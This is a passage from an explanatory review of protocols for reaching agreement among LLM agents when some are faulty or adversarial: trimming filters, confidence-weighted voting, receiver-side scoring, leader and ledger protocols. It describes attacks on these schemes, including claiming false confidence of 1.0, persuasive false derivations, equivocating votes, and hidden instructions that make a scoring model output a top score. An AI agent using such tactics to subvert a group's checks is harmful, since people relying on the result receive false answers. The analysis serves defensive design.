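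Berdoz and colleagues also instructed the faulty agents to cause deadlock, telling them that a missed deadline counted as a win and that voting to continue was usually the best choice. False agreement was rare, but these agents had little reason to seek it. Agents told to steer the group to a particular number might have produced more of it. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one adversarial strategy.

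### The trimming filter

Distributed-computing theory has had a method for converging on a number since the 1980s. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, relax the goal to *approximate agreement*. All honest members must finish within some small chosen distance of one another, and every final value must lie within the range of the honest members' starting values. In each round, an honest member does the following:

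1. It sends its current number to every member, including itself.
2. It collects n numbers, filling in a default for any that did not arrive.
3. It discards the f highest and the f lowest. This step is the trimming filter.
4. From the remaining numbers in ascending order, it picks the lowest and every f-th one after that. The average of these picks is its new number.

Suppose three honest members hold 10, 20 and 30, and a fourth, faulty member sends each of them a different number to keep their values apart. With f = 1, each honest member discards the lowest and highest numbers and averages the two that remain.

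| Member's number | Receives from the faulty member | All four numbers | After trimming | New number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 10, 20, 20, 30 | 20, 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 50 | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 20, 30 | 25 |

The honest members were 20 apart and are now 10 apart. Without trimming, the member that received 0 and the member that received 50 would compute averages 12.5 apart. The faulty member could keep them that far apart forever by sending the same two numbers every round.

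Trimming keeps the honest members within their original range because at most f of the numbers are false. A false number lower than every honest one must be among the f lowest, so the filter discards it. The same holds for a false number higher than every honest one. A false number can survive only if it lies between two honest ones, where it does little harm.

The numbers also have to converge. Any two honest members' lists differ in at most f entries, the ones from faulty members. Because the picks are f places apart, Dolev and colleagues show that no pick from one list exceeds the next pick from the other. The gaps between corresponding picks therefore don't overlap and together are no wider than the honest range, so the two averages differ by at most that range divided by the number of picks. When n ≥ 3f + 1 there are at least two picks, so the range at least halves every round, and a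 range of 50 falls below 1 in six rounds. With 17 members and two faults there are seven picks, and the range shrinks to at most a seventh of its size each round.

A version of the method works in an asynchronous network if n ≥ 5f + 1, even though no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement there.

### Fifteen agents and a filter

Anand and Pappas tested whether trimming helps language-model agents. They used fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model than those in the other experiment, and added a growing number of faulty ones. With f faulty agents, the group has 15 + f members, which satisfies the one-third limit up to f = 7, since 22 = 3 × 7 + 1. The agents did not give justifications or vote on when to stop. Each game ran for a fixed number of rounds and succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end, whatever it was.

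Without the filter, the agents often failed to agree even when the number of faulty agents was well below the limit. When a program trimmed the list before each honest agent saw it, the agents agreed in nearly 100 percent of 30 trials, and they continued to do so with more than seven faulty agents. Even 30 successes in 30 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 11 percent, but the difference from the unfiltered groups is too large to be due to chance.

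Anand and Pappas then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, with ten trials per entry:

| Temperature | No faulty agents, no filter | Two faulty, no filter | Two faulty, filter | Four faulty, no filter | Four faulty, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

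Giving the unfiltered agents more time did not help much. With six or nine faulty agents, they agreed in at most one trial out of ten, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With two faulty agents, they agreed in 40 percent of trials at 10 rounds, 70 percent at 20 and 20 percent at 30. That sequence has no sensible interpretation, and ten trials are too few to establish much. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent.

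A designer rarely knows the exact number of faulty agents, so Anand and Pappas also set the filter to discard six numbers from each end when only zero, two or four agents were faulty. The filtered groups agreed in every trial, while the unfiltered groups agreed in 60, 30 and 20 percent of trials respectively. Overestimating f is therefore safe, at least in this game. Anand and Pappas did not test an underestimate, which is more dangerous because some extreme values would then get through the filter.

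Even with no faulty agents, and so no lies to remove, the filter raised the success rate from 60 to 100 percent, which suggests that it also helps in another way. Discarding six numbers from each end of a list of fifteen leaves only the middle three, and a small model probably finds it easier to converge on three neighbouring numbers than on fifteen scattered ones. Part of the benefit in the other games may have come from this simplification rather than from defence against adversaries. In a network where only some pairs of agents could communicate, the filter added little because the unfiltered agents already did well.

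### Agreement without a right answer

The theorem guarantees success only to agents that run a proven rule, and even the filtered agents did not run one. Anand and Pappas kept the trimming step of the classical method but let the language model choose the next number, where Dolev and colleagues prescribe an average. A model that receives 20, 21 and 22 may still answer 35. The near-perfect success rate therefore measures how one model behaved in one game. To get the guarantee, the program would also have to calculate the average, leaving the language model with nothing to do.

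The filter's success beyond the limit is unsurprising, because the faulty agents made exactly the kind of proposals that trimming removes. Anand and Pappas assigned some of these agents to push toward 0 and others toward 50, and did not tell them about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

More importantly for debates, neither experiment tests whether a faulty agent can persuade honest ones of something false. In Anand and Pappas's game, the agents exchange no arguments, and a number that the faulty agents favour counts as a success if all the honest agents adopt it. Berdoz and colleagues' agents do exchange arguments, but their starting numbers are random, so an agent that gives up 17 for another agent's 31 has made no mistake, and the prompt encourages such changes. Neither experiment can therefore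 be used to estimate e, the number of honest agents that will endorse a false proposal.

The trimming filter doesn't protect against persuasion, because it works only if the honest agents' numbers are worth preserving. In the four-agent sum, suppose the faulty agent has convinced two of the other three that the answer is 48. The list is now 42, 48, 48, 48. With f = 1, the filter discards the highest and lowest numbers, which removes the only correct answer and leaves 48 and 48. A later study, *Persuasion from Within* (2026), tested trimming against one persuasive insider among three honest agents. Trimming also requires answers that can be ordered, so it can't be used to choose between unrelated options.

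### Stronger models

These two experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the failure rates are a poor guide to what current models would do. Studies of stronger models suggest that such models coordinate much better, but those studies use different games, usually with two options and no adversary.

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on 0 or 1 while exchanging messages only with their neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 67 percent of cases. Choosing between two values is easier than choosing among 51, since one of the two usually has a majority from the start.

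De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly different models follow a majority. One randomly chosen agent at a time sees the others' current choices between two equivalent options and picks again. If m is the share of agents backing the first option minus the share backing the second, then for nearly all the models the probability of picking the first option is close to

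P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the *majority force*, is zero for an agent that picks at random and grows with its tendency to follow the majority. If three quarters of the group back the first option, m is 0.5, and an agent with β = 2 joins them 88 percent of the time. Groups agree quickly when β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents.

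For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each of these has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the number game results, where larger groups did worse and the larger model did better.

A more recent model still fails under some conditions. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and paid them only if all chose the same colour, with half earning more for red and half for blue. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games, while six older open models together agreed in 165 of 2,160, though under a wider range of conditions. In a network of nine tightly connected clusters of four, however, the ChatGPT agents failed in all 30 games when they could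 not send messages and agreed in 18 of 30 when they could message their neighbours. An agent that follows the majority around it has no reason to change once its own cluster agrees, even if the next cluster has chosen the other colour.

Jones and colleagues attribute the newer model's success to its stronger tendency to follow the majority and its lower *stubbornness*, meaning that it less often held out against most of its neighbours. The same tendencies could be a weakness in a debate about a fact, because an agent that readily joins a majority will also join a mistaken one. A faulty agent that has persuaded enough other agents may need no further arguments to win over the rest.

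## Weighting and filtering messages by their apparent quality

An agent that follows the majority is wrong whenever the majority is, and the trimming filter works only on answers that have a natural order. Two methods try to avoid both problems by rating how likely each answer is to be right. CP-WBFT uses a rating from the agent that wrote the answer, while Self-Anchored Consensus uses one from the agent that reads it.

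### Confidence from the sender

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). The method builds on the observation that language models can to some extent detect when their own answers are unreliable, and it measures this confidence in two ways.

In the *prompted probe*, the agent solves the problem and then states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The prompt explains what each fifth of the scale means. For a mathematics problem, a number below 0.2 means that several approaches looked equally possible, and one above 0.8 means that the agent is certain and has verified its solution.

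The *internal probe* predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal computations, not from what the agent writes about itself. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The probe averages one layer's activations over the whole answer, compresses the result to 256 numbers and feeds them to a simple statistical classifier. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers already marked right or wrong. It correctly classified about 85 percent of test answers to school mathematics problems, but the researchers also used the test scores to choose the layer.

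Once every answer has a confidence, the method has two steps:

1. Each agent compares its own confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
2. A program averages the confidence of the agents behind each answer. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties.

If six agents support 48 with a confidence of 0.9 and one supports 42 with 0.95, then 42 wins, and it would still win if sixty agents supported 48 at 0.9. A quorum, by contrast, counts only how many agents support each answer. This difference explains both the method's most striking result and its main weakness.

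### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven in which they labelled six agents malicious. With the internal probe, the group's final answer was right on every mathematics, commonsense and safety question in every network they tried. It was also right on every mathematics and safety question when 14 of 15 agents were malicious. With the prompted probe and six malicious agents out of seven, the final answer was right on 90 to 100 percent of mathematics questions, 50 to 70 percent of commonsense questions, and 20 to 40 percent of safety questions, which asked about things that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as killing an opponent in a video game. Zheng and colleagues present these results as going well beyond the classical limit of one third.

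The "malicious" agents were weaker models. The tests with the prompted probe used one honest agent running GPT-4o-mini and six others running GPT-3.5-turbo. The tests with the internal probe used LLaMA3.1-8B and the older LLaMA3-8B. All the agents received the same instructions, which began by telling them they were helpful assistants. They followed the protocol and reported their confidence as asked, and none tried to make the group fail. Their mistakes were epistemic faults, in He and Yu's sense, rather than Byzantine ones.

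Many of the "malicious" agents answered correctly. In the mathematics test with the prompted probe, between 59 and 70 percent of the agents' first answers were right, or four or five out of seven. At most one of those came from the strong agent, so the "malicious" agents must have been right more than half the time. A plain majority vote would probably have done well too.

The internal probe faced harder conditions, since exactly one first answer in seven was right on every task. This is because Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task to separate the two models, and the strong model got all of them right while the weak one got all of them wrong. The six weak agents ran the same model on the same prompt with almost no randomness, so they probably gave nearly the same answer with nearly the same confidence. Each question therefore tested only whether the probe rated the strong model's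 correct answer above the weak model's wrong one. Going from 6 weak agents to 14 adds more copies of the wrong answer but doesn't make that comparison harder. Even if the questions had been a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent.

The internal probe also needs every agent's activations. Providers of commercial models generally do not reveal these, and an agent that someone else runs could submit fake ones. The probe is therefore most useful when one trusted operator runs all the models and wants to catch unintentional errors.

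### Why the one-third limit still stands

The theorem concerns the worst possible adversary, so a group that survives six well-meaning but weak models does not contradict it. In the same experiments, Zheng and colleagues used "traditional agents" with ready-made answers as a baseline. A fully connected group of seven of these agents reached the right result with three faulty members, although the one-third limit allows only two. This does not refute the theorem either, because four fixed right answers outvote three fixed wrong ones.

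The theorem also concerns agreement among honest members, and a group of seven with six faulty members has only one. Lamport and colleagues call the problem "vacuous" in this case. The one honest member can meet every requirement by ignoring the other six.

Zheng and colleagues instead measured whether the group's answer was correct. No theorem rules out a group finding the correct answer when only one member knows it. A program that reliably recognized correct answers, such as a proof checker, could pick out that member's answer whatever the others said. The internal probe does this imperfectly. Its success is evidence that activations carry information about correctness, but it has little to do with consensus.

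The prompted version is not guaranteed to withstand even one Byzantine agent. A faulty agent can claim a confidence of 1.0 for a false answer, and every neighbour that honestly reports less than 1.0 will adopt that answer.

### Scores from the receiver

Lee and colleagues designed Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, to close this loophole. Each agent rates the answers it receives and disregards whatever confidence their senders claim, an approach called receiver-side scoring. The method has one parameter, F, the greatest number of faulty neighbours that any reliable agent is supposed to have. It works as follows:

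1. Each agent answers the question alone and rates its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It scores each answer it has received. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently, evaluate the proposed answer and output a single number.
4. It looks at the neighbours whose answers scored below its own and drops the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are no more than F.
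5. It revises its answer. The model receives its current answer and the remaining ones, with the highest scores first, and an instruction to prefer high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.
6. It rates its new answer, and the group repeats steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

The method is based on the trimming filter but discards only low-scoring answers, since there is no reason to discard an answer for scoring too well. An agent always keeps answers that score at least as high as its own.

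In SAC, each agent calls its model once at the start and twice in every round. Seven agents therefore make 91 calls over six rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote.

### Robust networks

In a network where agents communicate only with certain neighbours, dropping messages can cut the group in two. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a kind of network that has this weakness despite being well connected. In a six-agent version, there are two teams of three, and each agent communicates with both teammates and one partner on the other team. Each agent therefore has three neighbours, and disconnecting the remaining agents would require removing at least three. Yet if every agent drops its partner's messages, the two teams lose contact.

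Suppose every agent on the first team holds the number 10, every agent on the second holds 20, and each agent discards the highest and lowest numbers it receives. An agent on the first team receives 10, 10 and 20. It discards the 20 and one of the 10s, so it stays at 10. Agents on the second team stay at 20 for the same reason, so the two teams never agree, even though no agent is faulty.

This network is not *r-robust* enough. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one of the groups has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If the two groups are the two teams, every agent has only one neighbour outside its group, so the network is only 1-robust. If all six agents could communicate with one another, it would be 3-robust. A fully connected network of n agents is r-robust for r up to n/2, rounded up.

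Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust. The two-team network does not meet this requirement for F = 1, because each agent might give its partner on the other team the lowest score and drop it, and then no messages would pass between the teams. In an (F + 1)-robust network, at least one of any two separate groups has a member with more outside neighbours than it can drop, so the two groups cannot both shut out all outside messages.

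F is the maximum number of faulty agents among each reliable agent's neighbors, not the total number in the network. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, call a set of faulty agents that meets this limit *F-local*. The assumption suits large networks, where an agent may know roughly how far to trust its neighbors but not how many agents are faulty overall.

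For averaging with a trimming filter, (F + 1)-robustness is necessary but may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that (2F + 1)-robustness suffices, and *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) reports that some 2F-robust networks still fail to agree. When there is at least one fault to tolerate, a 2F-robust network is also (F + 1)-robust, so (F + 1)-robustness, the condition that Lee and colleagues use, does not guarantee agreement even for plain numbers.

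### What the two properties prove

Lee and colleagues prove two properties of SAC on an (F + 1)-robust network. They define a *reliable* agent as one that never passes on wrong information, and they treat all other agents as Byzantine.

The first property is that every answer that survives an agent's filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, and at least one neighbour's answer always survives. If a Byzantine answer with a lower score than every reliable one got through, the filter must have used its F removals on answers that scored no better, and those must be Byzantine too. There would then be F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, one more than the assumption allows.

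This argument works only if the filtering agent is itself reliable, but the property as stated omits this restriction. A weak agent might rate its own answer at 0.2, the adversary's at 0.3 and those of its reliable neighbours at 0.9. No neighbour scores below 0.2, so the filter keeps every answer, including the adversary's, and does not protect the weak agent. The agent may still choose well because its prompt lists the better answers first.

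The second property is that even if every agent drops up to F neighbours, the network still has some agent whose information can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. That agent need not be honest.

Neither property amounts to agreement. Lee and colleagues' experiments use seven agents with F = 3, and their Byzantine agents may send different messages to different neighbours. Agreement and validity cannot both be guaranteed under those conditions, because the one-third limit requires at least ten agents when F = 3. Self-Anchored Consensus lets each agent finish with its own answer, and the experiments measure how often the individual or majority answers are correct.

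### The comparison

CP-WBFT, an earlier confidence-based method, did much worse than SAC in Lee and colleagues' groups of seven agents. Most groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, and the discussions lasted six rounds. But on HMMT-25, a set of problems from a student mathematics competition, four agents running GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries. In every round, an adversary sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question, and under CP-WBFT it also claimed a confidence of 1.0.

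The table gives the strong agents' accuracy before and after the discussion, in groups where every agent could communicate with every other.

| Benchmark | Strong and weak models | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 harder problems | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense170k, 30 questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500, full set | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
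| Five commonsense benchmarks, full sets | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% |
| AIME 2025, full set | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, full set | GPT-5.6-sol, no weak agents | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

On AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, every honest agent under CP-WBFT ended with a wrong answer to every problem. The smaller losses on MATH may be due to fully confident honest agents, since an agent switches only to a neighbour with strictly higher confidence. The HMMT-25 result shows that a much stronger model does not help if the rule for combining answers selects the one with the highest claimed confidence.

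The comparison is convincing evidence about self-reported confidence but weaker evidence about SAC. SAC ignores claims of confidence, so the adversary could attack it only with an answer to the wrong question, which a model that has just worked out its own solution should easily reject. The comparison also doesn't show how CP-WBFT's internal probe would perform if a trusted operator ran every model, which would prevent the adversary from making up its own score.

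On HMMT-25, a majority vote on the agents' first answers would have scored 100 percent and beaten both methods, because the four strong agents out of seven had every problem right before they exchanged any messages. SAC scored 93 percent with 13 times as many model calls. Discussion did help the small open models on MATH-500, where the weak agents improved from 42 to 55 percent and the strong ones also gained.

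SAC's results also depend on when the discussion stops. On Commonsense170k in the fully connected group, the strong agents started at 83 percent accuracy and scored 67, 80, 73, 77, 70 and 83 percent after each of the six rounds. On RTE, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, they started at 79 percent and scored 70, 77, 70, 78, 69 and 79 percent. Lee and colleagues mention the fluctuations on RTE but do not explain them. All their headline figures come from round six, and stopping one round earlier would have left the strong agents' accuracy at least 10 points lower on these two benchmarks.

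Further tests on 30 MATH problems varied the make-up of the group. With one, two or three adversaries alongside four strong agents, the majority of honest agents was right on 83 to 97 percent of problems under SAC and 37 to 60 percent under CP-WBFT. More adversaries did not consistently make SAC worse. Lee and colleagues see this as consistent with their robustness condition, but the same result would be expected if the adversaries' answers were easy to spot. In groups of nine, the majority of honest agents was right on 87 to 90 percent of problems under SAC.

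### When a falsehood scores well

SAC relies on true answers scoring higher than false ones. The two properties don't ensure this, because they relate scores only to other scores, not to the facts.

Suppose the four agents with the sum use SAC with F = 1 and send their working along with their answers. Agent 1 has the correct answer, 42, and rates it 0.8. Agents 2 and 3 also have 42, but their working is brief, and agent 1 scores them 0.75 and 0.7. It gives 0.9 to the faulty agent's polished derivation of 48. Agent 1 must drop the lowest score below its own, which is agent 3's. Its next prompt lists 48 first, with the highest score and an instruction to prefer high scores. The first property still holds, since both surviving answers score at least 0.7, but the filter has removed a correct answer and favored a wrong one.

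Receiver-side scoring stops a sender from inflating its own rating directly, but the sender can still raise it by argument, because the score comes from a language model that reads the sender's text and can be persuaded by it. Hidden instructions in the message might also work. The program takes the first number in the model's output as the score, so a message that gets the model to write "1" first receives the highest score.

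Persuasion also undermines the assumption about F, because Lee and colleagues count persuaded agents as Byzantine. If agent 4 persuades agent 2, agent 1 has two Byzantine neighbours, and a guarantee for F = 1 no longer applies.

Shared misconceptions can make the filter drop correct answers even without an adversary. If three agents believe that 2,047 is prime and score a fourth agent's answer of "composite" by solving the problem again, each will probably repeat its mistake. The correct answer then gets the lowest score, and the filter drops it. It would have a better chance if the fourth agent attached the factors 23 and 89, because multiplying two numbers is much easier than finding them. Receiver-side scoring helps most on questions like this one, where checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. On other questions, an agent that needs its neighbours' answers cannot score them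 well.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that SAC depends on the agents' underlying ability, and that an overconfident agent may give low scores to neighbours that are right and so keep its wrong answer. They also list the limits of their tests, which used groups of seven or nine agents, single-turn answers, and one kind of adversary, which replays stored answers and lies about its confidence. That adversary never argues for anything, but *Persuasion from Within* reports that against one trained to persuade, honest agents' accuracy fell from about 68 percent without an attack to 32 percent under CP-WBFT and 37 percent under SAC.

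## Protocols with committees, leaders, quorums and ledgers

Under Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent finishes with its own answer. Some services must return a single answer even if the machine that collects the agents' answers fails or misreports them. A filter alone cannot ensure this, so several projects have adopted whole protocols from distributed computing, with leaders, signed votes, quorums and sometimes a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. Each block of entries contains a short fingerprint, or *hash*, of the previous block. Altering a block changes its hash, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed.

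In these protocols, ordinary code can establish who voted, prevent equivocation and replace a failed leader, but a language model still judges the answers.

### Voting on a leader's answer

BlockAgents (Chen et al., 2024) is an early example. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes how it works. Worker agents propose answers, and evaluators judge them. The first evaluator to broadcast a valid block containing its assessments becomes the leader. The other evaluators debate the block for several rounds, and it joins the chain if a majority votes for it. If the leader cannot win a majority within a set number of rounds, the process restarts with a new leader.

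Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* that BlockAgents kept the effect of poisoning attacks on accuracy below 3 percent and the success rate of backdoor attacks below 5 percent. They describe it as protecting the training of models, whereas Jo and Park describe a system for answering questions, so it is unclear what these figures imply for a debate. The ledger makes votes hard to falsify once they are cast, but it does not stop evaluators from being persuaded during the debate that precedes the vote.

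Luo and colleagues propose a protocol of their own, in which the model that receives a user's question becomes the leader and the others are followers:

1. The leader answers the question and sends the question and its answer to the followers in encrypted form.
2. Each follower writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes against the leader only if it considers its own answer better.
3. If votes worth more than two thirds of the total weight support the leader, it combines them into a single signature that proves this.
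4. The followers check the signature and confirm. After confirmations worth more than two thirds of the weight, the leader adds its answer to the chain.

A model's weight depends on how good its answers have been and how trustworthy it has seemed. To set the starting weights, 15 volunteers rated ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on memory, everyday tasks, art, logic and programming.

Any two groups that each hold more than two thirds of the weight share more than one third of it, so conflicting answers cannot both pass if the faulty models hold at most a third of the *weight*. Luo and colleagues' proof instead limits the *number* of faulty models. It assumes n = 3f + 1 and treats the f faulty models as holding a share of f/n, which is correct only if all models have equal weight. If two of seven models are faulty, that share is 29 percent. But if those two had each gained 20 percent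 of the weight by answering well in the past, they would hold 40 percent. If the honest models were then split evenly, with 30 percent on each side, the faulty models could vote for both answers and give each 70 percent. The leader also assigns the weights, so a faulty leader could give more weight to other faulty models.

Followers in this protocol judge whether the leader's answer is better than their own, not whether it is right. In Jo and Park's seven-agent example, a mediocre leader wins under majority voting because the leader and the three agents with worse answers outnumber the three with better ones. A false answer with a convincing derivation can win in the same way. Luo and colleagues measure security by how often the leader gets the votes it needs, so a falsehood that convinced every follower would count as a success.

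### Workers and evaluators without a leader

Jo and Park designed DecentLLMs to avoid depending on a leader. It divides the agents into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which score them:

1. The user sends the question to all workers, and each answers without seeing the others' work.
2. The workers send their answers to the evaluators by *reliable broadcast*, a procedure that prevents a worker from giving different evaluators different answers.
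3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, which cover contradicted facts, invented facts, compliance with the instructions, fit with the context, and logic.
4. The evaluators exchange their scores, also by reliable broadcast. Each combines them in the same way and returns the answer with the highest combined score to the user.

All honest evaluators have the same scores and apply the same rule, so they choose the same answer. Jo and Park assume an honest majority in each group, a synchronous network and signed messages. Under those conditions, tolerating faults in more than a third of the members does not contradict the classical limit.

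The rule for combining scores is the *geometric median*. Each evaluator gives an answer five scores, which define a point in five-dimensional space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. One absurd score can move an average a long way, but the geometric median resists this because every point pulls on it with the same strength, however far away it is.

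Jo and Park tested DecentLLMs on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The workers ran open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, while the evaluators ran stronger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. DecentLLMs answered 71 questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote. Jo and Park estimated the two voting scores without holding votes, by assuming that the leader's answer was always the lowest-ranked one that could still pass. With nine workers, that is the fourth best answer for a two-thirds vote and the fifth best for a majority. A randomly chosen leader would often give a better answer. They did not compare DecentLLMs with a simple count of the workers' answers, or with letting the stronger evaluators answer the questions themselves.

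The speed benefit is clearer. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were faulty, because it needs only one exchange of scores. In simulations of the leader-based designs, which assumed the worst case of faulty agents leading one after another, each faulty agent added to the delay.

### A wrong answer that scored 83

One worked case in Jo and Park's paper shows how the evaluators scored ten answers. Eight evaluators were honest. The ninth was faulty and gave 100 to the faulty worker's answer and 0 to all the others. These are the scores of seven of the ten answers:

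| Worker | Answer | Scores from honest evaluators | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Right | 66 to 100 | 88.2 |
| 6 | Right | 66 to 100 | 84.5 |
| 1 | Right | 52 to 100 | 83.8 |
| 8 | Wrong | 49 to 100 | 83.0 |
| 2 | Right | 60 to 100 | 80.4 |
| 3 | Right | 19 to 100 | 55.6 |
| 9 (faulty) | Wrong | 0 to 39 | 28.5 |

Worker 8 was honest but wrong, and its answer came within about five points of winning. Of the eight honest evaluators, one scored it above the winning answer, three scored the two equally, and four scored it lower, one of them by a single point. Jo and Park acknowledge that the evaluators' scoring needs to be more reliable.

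The faulty evaluator supported worker 9, whose answer no honest evaluator rated above 39. It could have had more effect by supporting worker 8, an honest worker whose answer was wrong. The paper gives only total scores, which are not enough to recompute the geometric median, but the ordinary median of the totals gives an idea of the effect. If the faulty evaluator, one of nine, had given 100 to worker 8 and 0 to every other worker, worker 8's wrong answer would have won with a median of 85, against 84 for the best right answers.

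Jo and Park simulated the faulty workers by inserting advertisements and randomly changing numbers in their answers, so the faults were easy to recognize. They note that the answers contained "clear signs of malicious content" and that a less obvious attack might score well. The experiment shows that the evaluators can reject obviously corrupted text, but it does not test a false answer written to convince them, which reliable broadcast would deliver unaltered to every evaluator.

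In a further test, Jo and Park kept the eight honest evaluators and added more faulty ones. The system still chose a right answer with six faulty evaluators, but with seven it chose the faulty worker's. Jo and Park describe seven as beyond the method's limit, although eight out of 15 is still an honest majority and their formula for the geometric median allows seven. The system likely failed because the faulty evaluators all give the same perfect score, so they pull the geometric median toward that point with a combined strength of seven. The honest evaluators' scores differ, so they pull in slightly different directions, and their combined pull can be too weak to move the median off the perfect score.

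Jo and Park's paper combines existing components, reliable broadcast and the geometric median, and offers experimental evidence but no theorem or proof. The scores of workers 8 and 3 suggest that evaluation by language models is the weak part of the design, but they come from a single example and do not prove that agents need a new kind of verification.

### When an agreement is stable

DecentLLMs decides after one round of scoring, but debating agents may keep changing their answers, so a majority in one round may disappear in the next. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose Aegean, a protocol that determines when to stop the debate. The agents elect a leader, which collects answers from a majority of them and sends these, with the reasoning, to every agent. Each agent then revises its answer, and the leader collects a majority of the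 revisions and starts another round. If the leader stops responding, the agents elect a new one, which continues from the most recent set of answers it can find.

The leader returns an answer once at least α agents have given it in each of β consecutive rounds. Suppose there are three agents, α and β are both two, and the answers in the first round are 17, 17 and 13. The majority for 17 is not final yet. If one agent finds an error and the majority switches to 13 in the next round, the count for 13 starts at one, and the leader returns 13 only if that majority lasts another round.

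On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, stopping at the first agreement gave 85 percent accuracy. Requiring two rounds gave about 98 percent, and requiring three or four took longer without improving accuracy. Aegean was faster than a debate in which everyone finishes every round, because the leader does not wait for slow agents once enough others agree. With commercial models, it averaged 8 seconds per GSM8K problem instead of 49. It was less accurate than the full debate, scoring 97 percent compared with 98 on GSM8K, and 47 percent compared with 49.5 on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

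Aegean's guarantees cover only failures in which an agent stops responding. They require every agent to follow the protocol exactly for as long as it runs, so they do not apply to agents that lie. A dishonest leader could alter the answers it distributes or return an answer that no agent gave. Signatures would expose forged answers but would not prevent agents from being persuaded.

The proofs also rest on an assumption about the agents' reasoning. Ruan and colleagues suppose that some function, unknown to the agents, measures the quality of any answer. They assume that an agent that reads a set of answers always produces one at least as good as the best in the set, so quality never falls from one round to the next. Under this assumption, an agent that has seen the right answer can never be persuaded to give a wrong one.

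Ruan and colleagues' own test does not fully support this assumption. When Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, exchanged solutions with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, Llama's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 3 to 54 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 had started at 70 percent, so if the assumption held, Llama should have reached at least 70 percent after reading its solutions. DeepSeek-R1's own accuracy did not fall on any benchmark, which they take as evidence that strong models can filter out bad reasoning. However, the bad reasoning in this test came from Llama's unintentional mistakes, not from an adversary trying to persuade DeepSeek-R1.

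A stability rule removes chance agreements that soon dissolve, but not an agreement based on a lasting false belief. With three agents and both thresholds at two, a faulty agent needs to convince only one colleague. If both then repeat 48 for two rounds, the leader returns 48. More rounds would give the third agent more chances to correct its colleague, but would also give the faulty agent more chances to convince the third.

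### A valid certificate for the minority's verdict

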